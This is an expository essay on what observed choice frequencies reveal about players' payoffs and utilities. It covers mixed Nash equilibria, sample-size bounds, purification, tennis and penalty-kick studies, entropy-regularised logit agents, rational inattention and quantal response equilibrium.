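Because the constants are unknown, behaviour can't show whether the game is a dilemma. Subtracting 2 from a player's payoffs in the two cases where the other player chooses Dove leaves Hawk better by 1 in every case, so behaviour doesn't change. But both choosing Dove is now worth 1 and both choosing Hawk is worth 2, so there is no longer a dilemma.

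Lehtinen's point about unobserved outcomes is weaker when both players mix over all their actions, because every outcome then eventually occurs. But in equilibrium each player is indifferent between those actions, so there is no preference between them for Binmore's rule to record.

Binmore answers by taking his payoffs from one-person decisions, asking what a player would do if they knew the other had already chosen Dove. Lehtinen replies that this is a different situation from the game itself, and that if we admit such choices, we should also ask the player to choose between mutual Dove and mutual Hawk. Lehtinen seems right about definitions, but an observer who can offer the player gambles over all the outcomes can still estimate the payoffs by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, provided the player cares about the same things in the gambles and the game.

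### When one rare action changes the answer

So far the observer has known the mixes exactly. Barbara and colleagues ask how many rounds an observer who sees only the actions would need to watch. Each player has n actions and payoffs between −1 and 1. Each keeps one mix throughout and draws an action from it in every round, independently of the other player. The estimate of the feasible set has an error below ε if every table in the true set is within ε, entry by entry, of some table in the estimated set, and vice versa. The observer wants the error to be below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

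No number of rounds is enough in general, as a small example shows. Suppose Column always plays Left. If Row always plays Bottom, then Row's payoff from Bottom must be at least as high as from Top. If Row instead plays Top with some tiny probability π, then Top is in the support, so the two payoffs must be exactly equal.

Payoffs of 1 for Bottom and −1 for Top fit a Row who never plays Top. If Row instead plays Top with a small probability π, the nearest payoffs that fit are 0 for both, a change of 1 in each. This change stays the same however small π is, but the two versions of Row become harder to distinguish from their play as π shrinks. If π is one in a million, an observer who watches 10,000 rounds has a 99 per cent chance of seeing only Bottom.

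Barbara and colleagues prove that, for exact equilibria, any method that meets the accuracy requirement in every case needs a number of rounds at least proportional to

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\pi)\bigr)}$$

Since π can be as close to zero as we like, this has no upper limit. The result holds for zero-sum games as well as for games in general.

The same jump makes exact equilibrium a risky assumption when players make mistakes. Suppose Row much prefers Bottom but slips and plays Top once in 10,000 rounds. An observer who assumed exact equilibrium would have to conclude that Row is indifferent between them. (Models in which players respond noisily to each other avoid this by allowing inferior actions to occur.)

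The problem becomes manageable if the observer knows that every action in use has a probability of at least some minimum, π_min. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of rounds needed in the worst case is then

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\bigr)}+\frac{n+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The term on the left is the number of rounds needed to find the support. For example, an observer has to watch about 300 rounds to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an action that occurs 1 per cent of the time. The term on the right is the number of rounds needed to estimate the probabilities once the support is known, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. A simple method achieves this rate. The observer records the frequencies, then takes every payoff table for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium.

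In the proof for games in general, once the supports are right, the error in Row's payoffs is at most four times the total error in Column's probabilities, and the same bound holds with the players swapped. Row's own frequencies affect the estimate of Row's payoffs only by showing which actions Row uses, as in the x-game.

### Allowing for approximate equilibrium

Barbara and colleagues also consider players who are only in *approximate* equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain more than α by switching to another action. Suppose again that Row plays Top with probability π, and that Top is worse than Bottom by D. Row then loses πD on average by mixing instead of always playing Bottom. Approximate equilibrium allows a loss of up to α, so D can be as large as α/π.

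With α = 0.2 and π = 0.05, the limit on D is 4. Payoffs between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2, so we can no longer infer anything about how bad Top is from Row sometimes playing it. Top can be better than Bottom by at most 0.21, compared with 0.20 for a Row who never plays Top. The two feasible sets are almost the same, so the sudden jump has gone.

A small tolerance still makes the estimate expensive. For small ε, the number of rounds needed in the worst case is proportional to

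$$\frac{n+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\alpha}$$

so halving α doubles it. The difficulty comes from actions whose probability is about as small as α. If α is 0.1 and Row plays Top 5 per cent of the time, Top could be worse than Bottom by the full 2. At 6.5 per cent, it could be worse by at most 1.54. To find out whether a gap of 2 is feasible, the observer has to distinguish 5 per cent from 6.5 per cent.

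A larger α reduces the number of rounds needed but leaves more payoff tables in the feasible set, so the estimate is more reliable partly because it is less specific. Even so, an observer who believes the players are in exact equilibrium might prefer to estimate the approximate set, because it always contains the true payoffs and the observer can estimate it without knowing how rare the rarest action is.

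### A mix without anyone randomising

If Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom, why would Row play them in exactly the right proportions? John Harsanyi proposed an answer in 1973, now known as *purification*. In his account, the payoffs in a game only approximate what the players care about. Each player's true payoffs vary a little between occasions or between people, in ways the opponent can't see. Given their true payoffs, players almost always have one best action, and they take it. The probability of each action in the mix is then the proportion of *types*, or versions of the player's payoffs, for which that action is best.

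Suppose, for example, that in the x-game with x = 3, Row gets a small private bonus for playing Top, equally likely to take any value from −0.1 to 0.1, and Column gets a similar bonus for playing Left. In equilibrium, Row plays Top whenever the bonus is above about −0.005, and Column plays Left whenever the bonus is above about 0.05. Row therefore plays Top 52.5 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 25.1 per cent of the time, although neither player randomises. As the bonuses shrink towards zero, these frequencies approach the 50 and 25 per cent of the original equilibrium. Harsanyi showed that almost all mixed equilibria can be approximated in this way, as long as the players' private variations are independent of each other and continuously distributed.

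Row's frequency of Top does not show how many types of Row like Top, because a change in Row's tastes again mainly affects Column's behaviour. If Row's bonus runs from −0.02 to 0.18, nine out of ten types get something extra from Top, instead of half. Yet Row's frequency of Top rises only from 52.5 to 52.7 per cent. Column's frequency of Left falls from 25.1 to 23.1 per cent, which removes most of the advantage that Top would otherwise have.

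A player who is truly randomising reveals nothing by playing Top on a particular occasion, but a purified player who plays Top strictly prefers it on that occasion, if only slightly. An observer who could see the purified player's bonus could predict the choice.

Frequencies in a population also don't show whether any individual's choices vary. As Osborne points out, half of the players might always choose one action while the other half always choose the other. Anyone matched with a random player would then face the same odds as if every player tossed a coin. Following individuals over time would reveal the difference, but not if each person's payoffs fluctuated independently from one round to the next, because their choices would then look just like coin tosses.

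### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

To test the indifference condition, we need to know the expected payoff of each action. This is fairly easy in sport. A point in tennis, for example, has only two outcomes, so if a server cares only about winning the point, the expected payoff of serving left is the probability of winning after serving left. The condition then predicts equal success rates on both sides.

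Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, tested this on ten matches between top professionals. They treated each match as four separate games, because the chances of winning depend on who is serving and from which side of the court. This gave them 40 games with 3,026 first serves to the left or right. Servers won 64 per cent of points when serving left and 65 per cent when serving right. Tested individually, only one of the 40 games showed a significant difference at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about two. A joint test of all 40 gave a p-value of 0.852, so it does not reject equal win rates.

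The servers often chose one direction much more than the other. At the 1997 US Open, Korda served left on 55 of 74 points from one side of the court. He won 76 per cent of those points and 84 per cent of the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. His habit of serving left doesn't show that serving left worked better for him.

We learn more from the test about the receiver than about the server. Walker and Wooders could see where each serve went and who won the point, but not which side the receiver was expecting. In their numerical example, chosen to resemble the data, a serve to the left wins 58 per cent of points if the receiver expects left and 79 per cent if he expects right. A serve to the right wins 73 per cent if the receiver expects left and 49 per cent if he expects right. The two serves win equally often, at 65 per cent, only if the receiver expects left two-thirds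 of the time. Wooders explains in NYU Abu Dhabi's *Experts Test Game Theory on World's Top Tennis Players* that the receiver's best position is the one that makes the server indifferent.

In addition to equal win rates, the theory requires each serve to be independent of the ones before it. Walker and Wooders found that the players changed direction too often for their serves to be independent. An opponent who noticed could in principle exploit this, even though the overall win rates were equal.

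A much larger study, *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023), largely supports the result on win rates. It used nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches. Win rates were very close to the prediction for men and somewhat less close for women, and higher-ranked players fitted the theory better. Wooders thinks the difference between men and women may come from serve speed, which averages 160 kilometres per hour for men and 135 for women. A receiver who is in the wrong place has more time to recover from a slower serve, so the mistake does less harm.

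Results for penalty kicks are similar. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) reported that success rates were the same across the players' strategies. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found the same in a separate set of kicks from professional matches. In both studies, the players' choices were also independent of their earlier ones, unlike in tennis.

With penalties, researchers can see which way the goalkeeper dives, so they can estimate the payoff table directly. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of lecture slides, reduce Palacios-Huerta's 1,417 kicks to two directions. The kicker's chances of scoring are:

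| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% | 70% |

For this table, the indifference condition implies that the kicker shoots left 38 per cent of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 42 per cent of the time. The kicker then scores on about 80 per cent of kicks to either side. An observer who knew only these two frequencies and that the game was zero-sum could recover the relative sizes of all the gaps between the table's entries. They couldn't recover the 80 per cent scoring rate, because both players would behave in exactly the same way if every entry were half as large.

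All these tests depend on grouping kicks or serves correctly. Suppose a kicker faces two goalkeepers 100 times each. Against the weaker one he scores 90 per cent of the time on either side and shoots left on 80 kicks. Against the stronger one he scores 60 per cent of the time on either side and shoots left on 20. He is indifferent between the sides against each goalkeeper, but in the combined data he scores on 84 per cent of kicks to the left and 66 per cent of kicks to the right. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a working paper, shows that treating different opponents as identical leads researchers to wrongly reject the theory. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, avoided the problem by having junior players take penalties repeatedly against the same opponents, and obtained results consistent with equilibrium.

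### What equal success rates say about payoffs

The equal success rates don't confirm researchers' assumption that players want to win. A server with the same chance of winning on either side would be indifferent between them whether the server wanted to win, wanted to lose or didn't care. Our reasons for believing that professionals want to win are the prize money and their years of training. The percentages in the payoff tables measure skill, since with only two outcomes, all we can learn about a player's utilities is which outcome the player prefers.

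Win rates can, however, be evidence of whether the player cares about anything besides winning. Suppose that serving left tired the server, and that he would give up three percentage points of his chance of winning to avoid it. In equilibrium, he would serve to both sides only if the receiver left him a win rate three points higher on the left. Equal win rates are therefore evidence against hidden dislikes of this kind, but only against strong ones. If receivers in Walker and Wooders' example expected left half the time instead of two-thirds, the server would win 68.5 per cent of points when serving left and 61 per cent when serving right. Their joint test would detect a gap of that size, present in all 40 games, only 58 per cent of the time.

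## How does an entropy term turn a utility function into a distribution over actions?

A tennis server who wins as often on the left as on the right has no reason of his own to choose one side more often. An agent that values entropy as well as utility does have such a reason, and its own utilities determine exactly how often it takes each action. It chooses its probabilities p(a) to maximise

$$F(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)+\tau H(p)$$

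where H is the entropy and τ, the *temperature*, is the weight on entropy relative to utility. If τ is positive, the agent gains something by spreading its choices.

### From utilities to probabilities

Suppose the agent moves a small amount of probability from action b to action a. Per unit of probability, its expected utility changes by u(a) − u(b) and its entropy by ln p(b) − ln p(a). The move therefore helps as long as u(a) − τ ln p(a) is larger than u(b) − τ ln p(b). Each such move raises p(a) and so narrows the difference. At the best distribution no move helps, which means that u(a) − τ ln p(a) has the same value, V, for every action. Rearranging gives p(a) = exp((u(a) − V)/τ), and since the probabilities must sum to 1,

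$$p(a)=\frac{\exp(u(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(u(b)/\tau)}$$

This is the *logit rule*, which computer scientists usually call softmax and physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. It gives every action a positive probability, however bad the action is, because ln p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so giving an action a small enough probability always adds enough entropy to outweigh its low utility.

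If A, B and C have utilities of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 and the temperature is 1, the exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, so the agent chooses 60/30/10. Its expected utility is 1.40 and its entropy 0.90, for a total of 2.30. Always taking A would give 1.79, and an even split would give 2.06. The same utilities produce very different behaviour at other temperatures:

| Temperature | A | B | C | Expected utility |
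|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.62 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.21 |
| 10 | 36% | 34% | 30% | 1.02 |

Unlike a player in a mixed equilibrium, the agent takes better actions more often than worse ones and need not be indifferent between the actions it uses. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) stress the contrast with plain expected utility, which gives an agent no reason to randomise in a single choice.

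### Departing from a default

Ortega and Lee's own model is slightly more general. It replaces the entropy term with a penalty for departing from a *reference distribution* r, the agent's default behaviour. The agent maximises

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)-\tau\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{r(a)}$$

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of p from r, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The argument about moving probability works as before, except that u(a) − τ ln(p(a)/r(a)) is now the quantity that must be equal across actions. The solution is

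$$p(a)=\frac{r(a)\exp(u(a)/\tau)}{\sum_b r(b)\exp(u(b)/\tau)}$$

If the default is an even split, this reduces to the logit rule. Otherwise, the most frequent action may be the worst one. Suppose the default probabilities of actions A, B and C are 80%, 10% and 10%, and the agent chooses them with probabilities 60%, 30% and 10%. The agent has cut A's probability to three-quarters of its default, tripled B's and left C's unchanged. At τ = 1, B's utility is therefore 1.10 higher than C's, and A's is 0.29 lower than C's, even though the agent takes A more often than B and C combined.

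Ortega and Lee prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if it were playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent picks its distribution first. The adversary then reduces the utility of each action, but loses an amount that grows exponentially with the reduction. The adversary's best response is to reduce utility most for the actions that the agent has raised furthest above their default shares. At the solution, every action has the same utility after the reductions, so the agent is indifferent between its actions, like the penalty taker. The same frequencies could therefore come from a taste for variety or from caution about an environment that might turn hostile.

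### Reading the utilities back

To infer utilities from frequencies, we take the ratio of two logit probabilities. The denominator cancels, leaving

$$u(a)-u(b)=\tau\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

If the 60/30/10 agent has τ = 1, A's utility is 0.69 higher than B's, and B's is 1.10 higher than C's. If τ = 2, the gaps double to 1.39 and 2.20. Both cases give exactly 60/30/10, so no amount of data from this menu can show which is right. The frequencies determine only the ratio of the utility gaps to the temperature τ.

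The choice frequencies determine the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. At any temperature, B's utility lies 61 per cent of the way from C's to A's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles would also place B on this scale, without relying on the logit rule. Even the ranking of the actions depends on the assumption that τ is positive. Ortega and Lee also allow negative values, which describe behaviour that works against the utility function, so that the most frequent action has the lowest utility.

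The temperature matters because a logit agent's behaviour depends on the scale of its utilities. Doubling every utility doesn't change an expected-utility agent's choices, but at a fixed temperature it squares the ratios between a logit agent's choice frequencies. Ratios of 6:3:1 become 36:9:1, so an agent that chose three actions 60%, 30% and 10% of the time now chooses them about 78%, 20% and 2% of the time.

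If an observer knows the size of one utility gap, the ambiguity disappears. Suppose A pays $18, B pays $11 and C pays nothing, and the agent's utility is the amount of money. If the agent chooses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the temperature is about $10. The observer can't confirm the link between money and utility from these frequencies, so it has to come from somewhere else.

Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. If an observer sees A, B and C chosen exactly 60, 30 and 10 times in 100 trials and knows that τ is 1, the plausible range for the utility gap between A and B is about 0.25 to 1.13, and for the gap between B and C about 0.38 to 1.81. The utilities of rare actions are the hardest to estimate. If C never appeared in the sample, the formula would give it a utility of minus infinity.

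### Jaynes's use of maximum entropy

The logit formula also appears in a method that involves no claim about what an agent wants. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed maximising entropy as a general rule for inference from incomplete information. The usual statement of the rule, given in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy among all those compatible with the data. According to SFI Press' *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, the idea is to use all the information available and no more.

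Suppose an analyst knows that the three actions pay $18, $11 and nothing, and that an agent has earned an average of $14.10, but hasn't seen the choices themselves. Many distributions fit. The agent might have taken A 44 per cent of the time and B 56 per cent, for instance, and never C. To apply Jaynes's rule, the analyst maximises entropy subject to the known average. The solution has the form

$$p(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta u(a))}{\sum_b\exp(\beta u(b))}$$

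and the analyst adjusts β until the average comes out at $14.10. That happens when β is about 0.1 per dollar, and the distribution is 60/30/10. This is the logit rule with a temperature of $10, since β is just 1/τ.

But the analyst hasn't learned that the agent likes entropy, or even that it randomises, since it may follow a strict timetable. If the analyst later finds that the agent takes A 44% of the time, B 56% and never C, the 60/30/10 guess was wrong, but it was still the least committal guess available at the time. The same finding would refute the claim that the agent itself maximises utility plus τ times entropy, because such an agent would take C about 10% of the time.

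The two uses also differ in what they hold fixed. If all the prizes doubled, an agent whose temperature stayed at $10 would move to about 78/20/2. With Jaynes's rule, the analyst can't predict the new distribution without knowing the new average. If the average has also doubled, the rule gives 60/30/10 again.

### When information is costly

An agent that cares only about utility can still choose actions with logit frequencies if processing information uses resources. In Ortega and Braun's *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013), the agent weighs expected utility against the resources used to process information, and its choices follow the same exponential distributions that physicists use for heat. The reference distribution describes what the agent would do without further thought.

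In Ortega and Lee's account, the agent tries to maximise ordinary expected utility but runs out of resources. To an outside observer, the interrupted planning looks as if the agent were optimising the penalised objective, although the agent isn't weighing the penalty in its decision. They add that the agent can choose by sampling, without evaluating every action.

In one such procedure, the agent draws a candidate from its default distribution and accepts it with probability exp((u(a) − u\*)/τ), where u\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the candidate, it draws again. If the default is uniform, the temperature is 1, and A, B and C have utilities of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the agent always accepts A, accepts B half the time and accepts C one time in six. These rates are in the ratio 6:3:1, so it chooses A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. It needs 1.8 draws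 on average. At a temperature of 0.5 it would need about 2.3, so here a lower temperature means more effort. An observer who knew the procedure would regard the 10 per cent for C as a result of stopping early, not as something the agent wanted.

Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015) derives a similar formula from uncertainty about payoffs. The agent doesn't know what each action is worth, but it can investigate before it chooses. It decides what to find out and how precisely, and pays λ for each unit by which it expects to reduce the entropy of its beliefs. This cost is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the agent would have to ask. If the true payoffs are v, the best strategy takes action i with probability

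$$P_i(v)=\frac{P_i^0\exp(v_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j P_j^0\exp(v_j/\lambda)}$$

Here the price of information takes the place of the temperature, and the weight P⁰ takes the place of the reference distribution. P⁰ is how often the agent chooses each action, averaged over all the payoffs it thought possible, rather than a default it starts with. If the actions look alike before the agent investigates, the weights are equal and the formula is the plain logit rule.

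When the actions don't look alike, plain logit can give the wrong utilities. Matějka and McKay use the example of a traveller who chooses between a train of known speed and buses of unknown speed. Take a version with one bus, which is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal probability. The train is worth 0.6, and λ is 0.5. The traveller then takes the bus 50 per cent of the time when it is fast and 12 per cent of the time when it is slow, or 31 per cent overall. An observer who saw only the days with a fast bus and applied plain logit would conclude that the two were worth the same, although the bus is worth 0.4 more on those days. Dividing by the overall frequencies first gives the right answer:

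$$0.5\left[\ln\frac{0.497}{0.307}-\ln\frac{0.503}{0.693}\right]\approx 0.4$$

So the observer also has to see the traveller's choices on slow days. If the train were worth more than about 0.72, even that wouldn't help, because the traveller would always take the train without checking the bus.

The logit form comes from measuring the information cost by entropy. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for one given set of prior beliefs, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model. In such a model, the agent adds random noise to each utility and takes the option that then looks best. The logit rule is the case where the noise terms are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution. Matějka and McKay note that this distribution has no clear economic or psychological justification.

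### Any frequencies fit some utility function

How much has an observer learned on finding that a logit agent could have produced the frequencies in one menu? Nothing, as a short proof shows. Take any distribution p that gives every action a positive probability, and define the utility of each action as u(a) = τ ln p(a). If an agent with these utilities chose some distribution q, its objective would be

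$$F(q)=\tau\sum_a q(a)\ln p(a)-\tau\sum_a q(a)\ln q(a)=\tau\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

Since ln x ≤ x − 1, the last sum is at most Σ(p(a) − q(a)) over the actions with positive q(a), which can't exceed zero. The last sum equals zero only when q = p, so p is the unique optimum.

The proof uses no facts about the agent. A loaded die also maximises utility plus entropy if we set the utility of each face to τ times the log of its probability, so that a six with a 30 per cent chance has utility τ ln 0.3. On a single menu, the utdata description therefore only restates the frequencies. Three options have two independent frequencies and two utility gaps, so the utilities can fit any nonzero frequencies exactly. The description can be wrong only if the same utilities also have to account for choices from other menus.

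Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, start from the link between utility and probability. They require that utilities be real numbers, that more probable events have higher utility, and that utilities add up, apart from a constant. For example, the utility of coffee and a croissant should be the utility of coffee plus the utility of a croissant given the coffee. If n events each have probability p given the ones before, the probability of all of them is pⁿ, but their utility, apart from the constant, must be n times the utility of one. Only a logarithm turns powers into multiples, so utility must be α ln p + β, with α positive.

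The theorem is correct, but the second requirement assumes what an observer would want to find out. The absent-minded driver reaches home less often than either of the other two outcomes, so home would have the lowest utility on Ortega and Braun's definition. In another paper, *A conversion between utility and information*, they say that an observer might attribute purpose even to a system with no explicit reward signal. Attributing purpose is a reasonable way to describe the system's tendencies, but it can't also be evidence that the system has goals.

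If the observer knows nothing about the reference distribution, the data can't rule out any utility function. For any utilities u, setting r(a) proportional to p(a) exp(−u(a)/τ) makes the formula for a penalised agent return p. For instance, an agent that values A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2 will choose them 60/30/10, the reverse of its preference order, if its temperature is 1 and its reference distribution is about 83/15/2.

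An agent could also spread its choices because its objective subtracts τ/2 times the sum of the squared probabilities, instead of adding an entropy term. At the optimum, u(a) − τp(a) is then the same for every action the agent uses, so at τ = 1 the utility gaps for the 60/30/10 agent are 0.3 between A and B and 0.2 between B and C. This puts B 40 per cent of the way from C to A, compared with 61 per cent under the entropy model. Both models fit the choice probabilities perfectly, so the relative sizes of the gaps also depend on an assumption that we can't test with a single menu.

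### Utility as a target distribution

There is another way to turn utilities into probabilities. In johnswentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, the probabilities describe a world the agent is aiming for. Given a utility function over outcomes x, define a target distribution t(x) proportional to exp(αu(x)), with α positive. If the agent's actions lead to outcomes with distribution q, the *cross-entropy* of q relative to t is

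$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln t(x)=-\alpha\sum_x q(x)\,u(x)+\text{constant}$$

The agent therefore minimises cross-entropy exactly when it maximises expected utility. Cross-entropy is the average length of a message that describes the outcome in a code designed for the target. In the post's example, a builder turns piles of lumber into a house. The code has short descriptions for worlds with a house in them, so the builder's work shortens the description of the world.

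An agent that minimises the cross-entropy between its outcome distribution q and a target distribution t won't generally match the target. Suppose t gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the agent can bring about any distribution it likes. Always producing A gives a cross-entropy of 0.51, while matching the target gives 0.90. Cross-entropy, like expected utility, is linear in q, so the agent does best by always producing A. To make it match the target, we have to put the entropy term back into the objective by subtracting the entropy of q from the cross-entropy, which leaves the divergence of q from t. johnswentworth splits cross-entropy in the same way and notes that only the divergence matters if the agent can't change the entropy. The post adds that one can rewrite any such problem so that the entropy is constant, by including extra random events in the description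 of the world.

The construction also works only if the exponentials have a finite sum. The sum is infinite for an agent whose utility equals the number of paperclips in the world, with no upper limit, so that agent has no proper target distribution. When a commenter raised this, johnswentworth suggested leaving the target unnormalised and using it only to compare the description lengths of different outcomes.

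The order of the two distributions matters too. Leon Lang points out in a comment on the post that people who train generative models start with the true distribution and adjust the model to match it, whereas the agent adjusts the world to match its target. Swapping the two changes the decision. Suppose a good state has a utility of 0.001 and a bad state 0. A red button produces the good state 99 per cent of the time and a blue button 50 per cent, so red is clearly better. With α = 1, the target is almost an even split, because the difference in utility is so small. The cross-entropies are:

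| | Red button | Blue button | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over outcomes, code for the target | 0.6927 | 0.6931 | Red |
| Average over the target, code for outcomes | 2.31 | 0.69 | Blue |

The calculation in the lower row favours blue because it rewards the agent for matching the target's even split, regardless of which state is better. The result also depends on the scale of the utilities. If we multiply them by 2,000, the target gives the good state a probability of 88 per cent, and red has the lower value in both rows. An expected-utility maximiser presses red on either scale. But a logit agent at τ = 1 that could choose the state directly would pick the good one about 50 per cent of the time on the original scale and 88 per cent on the larger one.

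## Can payoffs be recovered from players who respond noisily to each other?

Experimenters have often used *asymmetric matching pennies*, a family of games that includes the x-game. Row wins if the players match, Column wins if they don't, and one of Row's prizes is larger than the other. In a Nash equilibrium, the size of Row's larger prize affects Column's behaviour but not Row's. In the laboratory, however, when that prize grows, Row more often chooses the action that can win it. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) cites four experiments that found this *own-payoff effect*, including those of Ochs (1995) and Goeree and Holt (2001).

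When players' choice frequencies depend on their own payoffs, an observer can learn something about the payoffs from those frequencies. To work out how much, the observer needs a theory in which both players are noisy and each responds to the other's noise.

### Noise on both sides

In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed *quantal response equilibrium*, a theory of players who respond noisily to each other. Each player's expected payoff from an action depends on how often the opponent plays each of theirs. A random error distorts each of these expected payoffs, and the player takes the action that then looks best. In equilibrium, players still make these errors, but each correctly anticipates how often the opponent's noisy responses lead to each action.

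If the errors are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, each player follows the logit rule. In the x-game, where Row plays Top with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q, this means

$$p=\frac{e^{xq/\tau}}{e^{xq/\tau}+e^{(1-q)/\tau}}\qquad q=\frac{e^{(1-p)/\tau}}{e^{(1-p)/\tau}+e^{p/\tau}}$$

Each probability depends on the other, so the equations have to hold together. Their solutions show the own-payoff effect:

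| x | Nash equilibrium | τ = 0.2 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top 50%, Left 50% | Top 50%, Left 50% | Top 50%, Left 50% |
| 3 | Top 50%, Left 25% | Top 60%, Left 27% | Top 66%, Left 42% |
| 9 | Top 50%, Left 10% | Top 70%, Left 12% | Top 89%, Left 31% |

As x rises, a noisy Column plays Left less often, but not by enough to offset the larger prize, so Row plays Top more often. As the temperature falls towards zero, play approaches the Nash equilibrium.

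Small errors can also have large effects when players respond to each other's errors. Goeree and colleagues mention the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a sum, both receive the lower one, and the player who named it gets a bonus at the other's expense. The Nash equilibrium is to name the lowest sum allowed, but for some bonus sizes, players in the logit equilibrium nearly always name sums close to the highest allowed.

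Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, mention that the errors could be miscalculations or could reflect things players care about that the model leaves out. The second possibility resembles Harsanyi's private bonuses, except that Harsanyi let the bonuses shrink to zero and McKelvey and Palfrey keep them.

### From frequencies back to payoffs

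To recover the payoffs, we take the logarithm of the ratio between each player's two probabilities:

$$\tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=xq-(1-q)\qquad\qquad \tau\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=(1-p)-p$$

An observer who has seen p and q can substitute them into these equations, which are then linear in the payoffs. If τ were zero, the left-hand sides would vanish and the equations would reduce to the Nash indifference conditions, in which a player's own frequencies do not appear.

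Suppose Row plays Top 60 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 45 per cent of the time. The observer knows every payoff except x. Column's equation becomes −0.201τ = −0.2, so τ is about 1. If Row has the same temperature, Row's equation becomes 0.405 = 0.45x − 0.55, so x is about 2.12. An observer who assumed Nash play would have estimated x at 1.22 and could not have explained why Row plays Top 60 per cent of the time.

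This estimate needs a lot of data. If Column plays Left 45 times in 100 rounds, the true probability could easily be 50 per cent, in which case Column isn't responding to Row and the temperature could be anything. After 10,000 rounds with the same frequencies, the plausible range for x is about 1.9 to 2.3.

More data can't justify assuming a common temperature, though. The observer can infer Column's temperature from Column's play, but has assumed that Row's is the same. If Row's temperature were 0.5, x would be 1.67, and if it were 2, x would be 3.02. The assumption is also doubtful, because Haile and colleagues report that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) couldn't fit their subjects' play in asymmetric games with one logit parameter and proposed a separate one for each player.

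The exact fit does not support the model either, because the observer used two frequencies to find two unknowns. It would have counted against the logit model if both Top and Left had come up more than half the time, since a Column who saw Row favour Top should favour Right.

### How many payoffs can the equations determine?

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, apply the same method to zero-sum games of any size. They model each player as maximising expected payoff plus a known temperature times entropy, which leads to the same logit equations. If Row has m actions and Column has n, comparing each of a player's other actions with their first gives m − 1 equations for Row and n − 1 for Column, or m + n − 2 in total. With ten actions each, there are only 18 equations for a payoff table with 100 entries.

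Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs follow a simpler pattern:

$$Q(a,b)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\theta_k\,\phi_k(a,b)$$

The features φ are known, but the d weights θ have to be inferred. If two firms compete over delivery routes, for example, the features might be the revenue and delay from each pair of routes, and the weights would measure how much each feature matters. The weights are unique exactly when the matrix of coefficients in the equations has *rank* d, meaning that d of the equations are independent. Uniqueness therefore requires d to be at most m + n − 2, but even a smaller d does not guarantee it.

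A zero-sum game with two actions each shows how the rank condition can fail. Let Row win θ₁ from Column at Top and Left, θ₂ at Bottom and Right, and nothing otherwise, with τ = 1. The equations are

$$q\theta_1-(1-q)\theta_2=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad -p\theta_1+(1-p)\theta_2=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If Row plays Top 51 per cent of the time and Column plays Left 26 per cent of the time, the only solution is roughly θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 1. But if both players choose each action half the time, both equations reduce to θ₁ = θ₂. The prizes could then both be 1, both be 100 or both be zero, even though the observer knows the temperature.

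When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues report a set of weights instead of a single estimate. The set contains every combination that satisfies the equations to within a tolerance and whose sum of squared weights is below a preset limit, without which the set would be unbounded. The tolerance shrinks as the number of rounds N grows, and the estimated set approaches the true feasible set with an error proportional to 1/√N. Every action has a positive probability under the logit rule, so a very rare action doesn't cause the sudden jump in the feasible set that it causes under Nash play. A rare action still makes estimation harder, because a small error in a tiny frequency becomes a large error in its logarithm.

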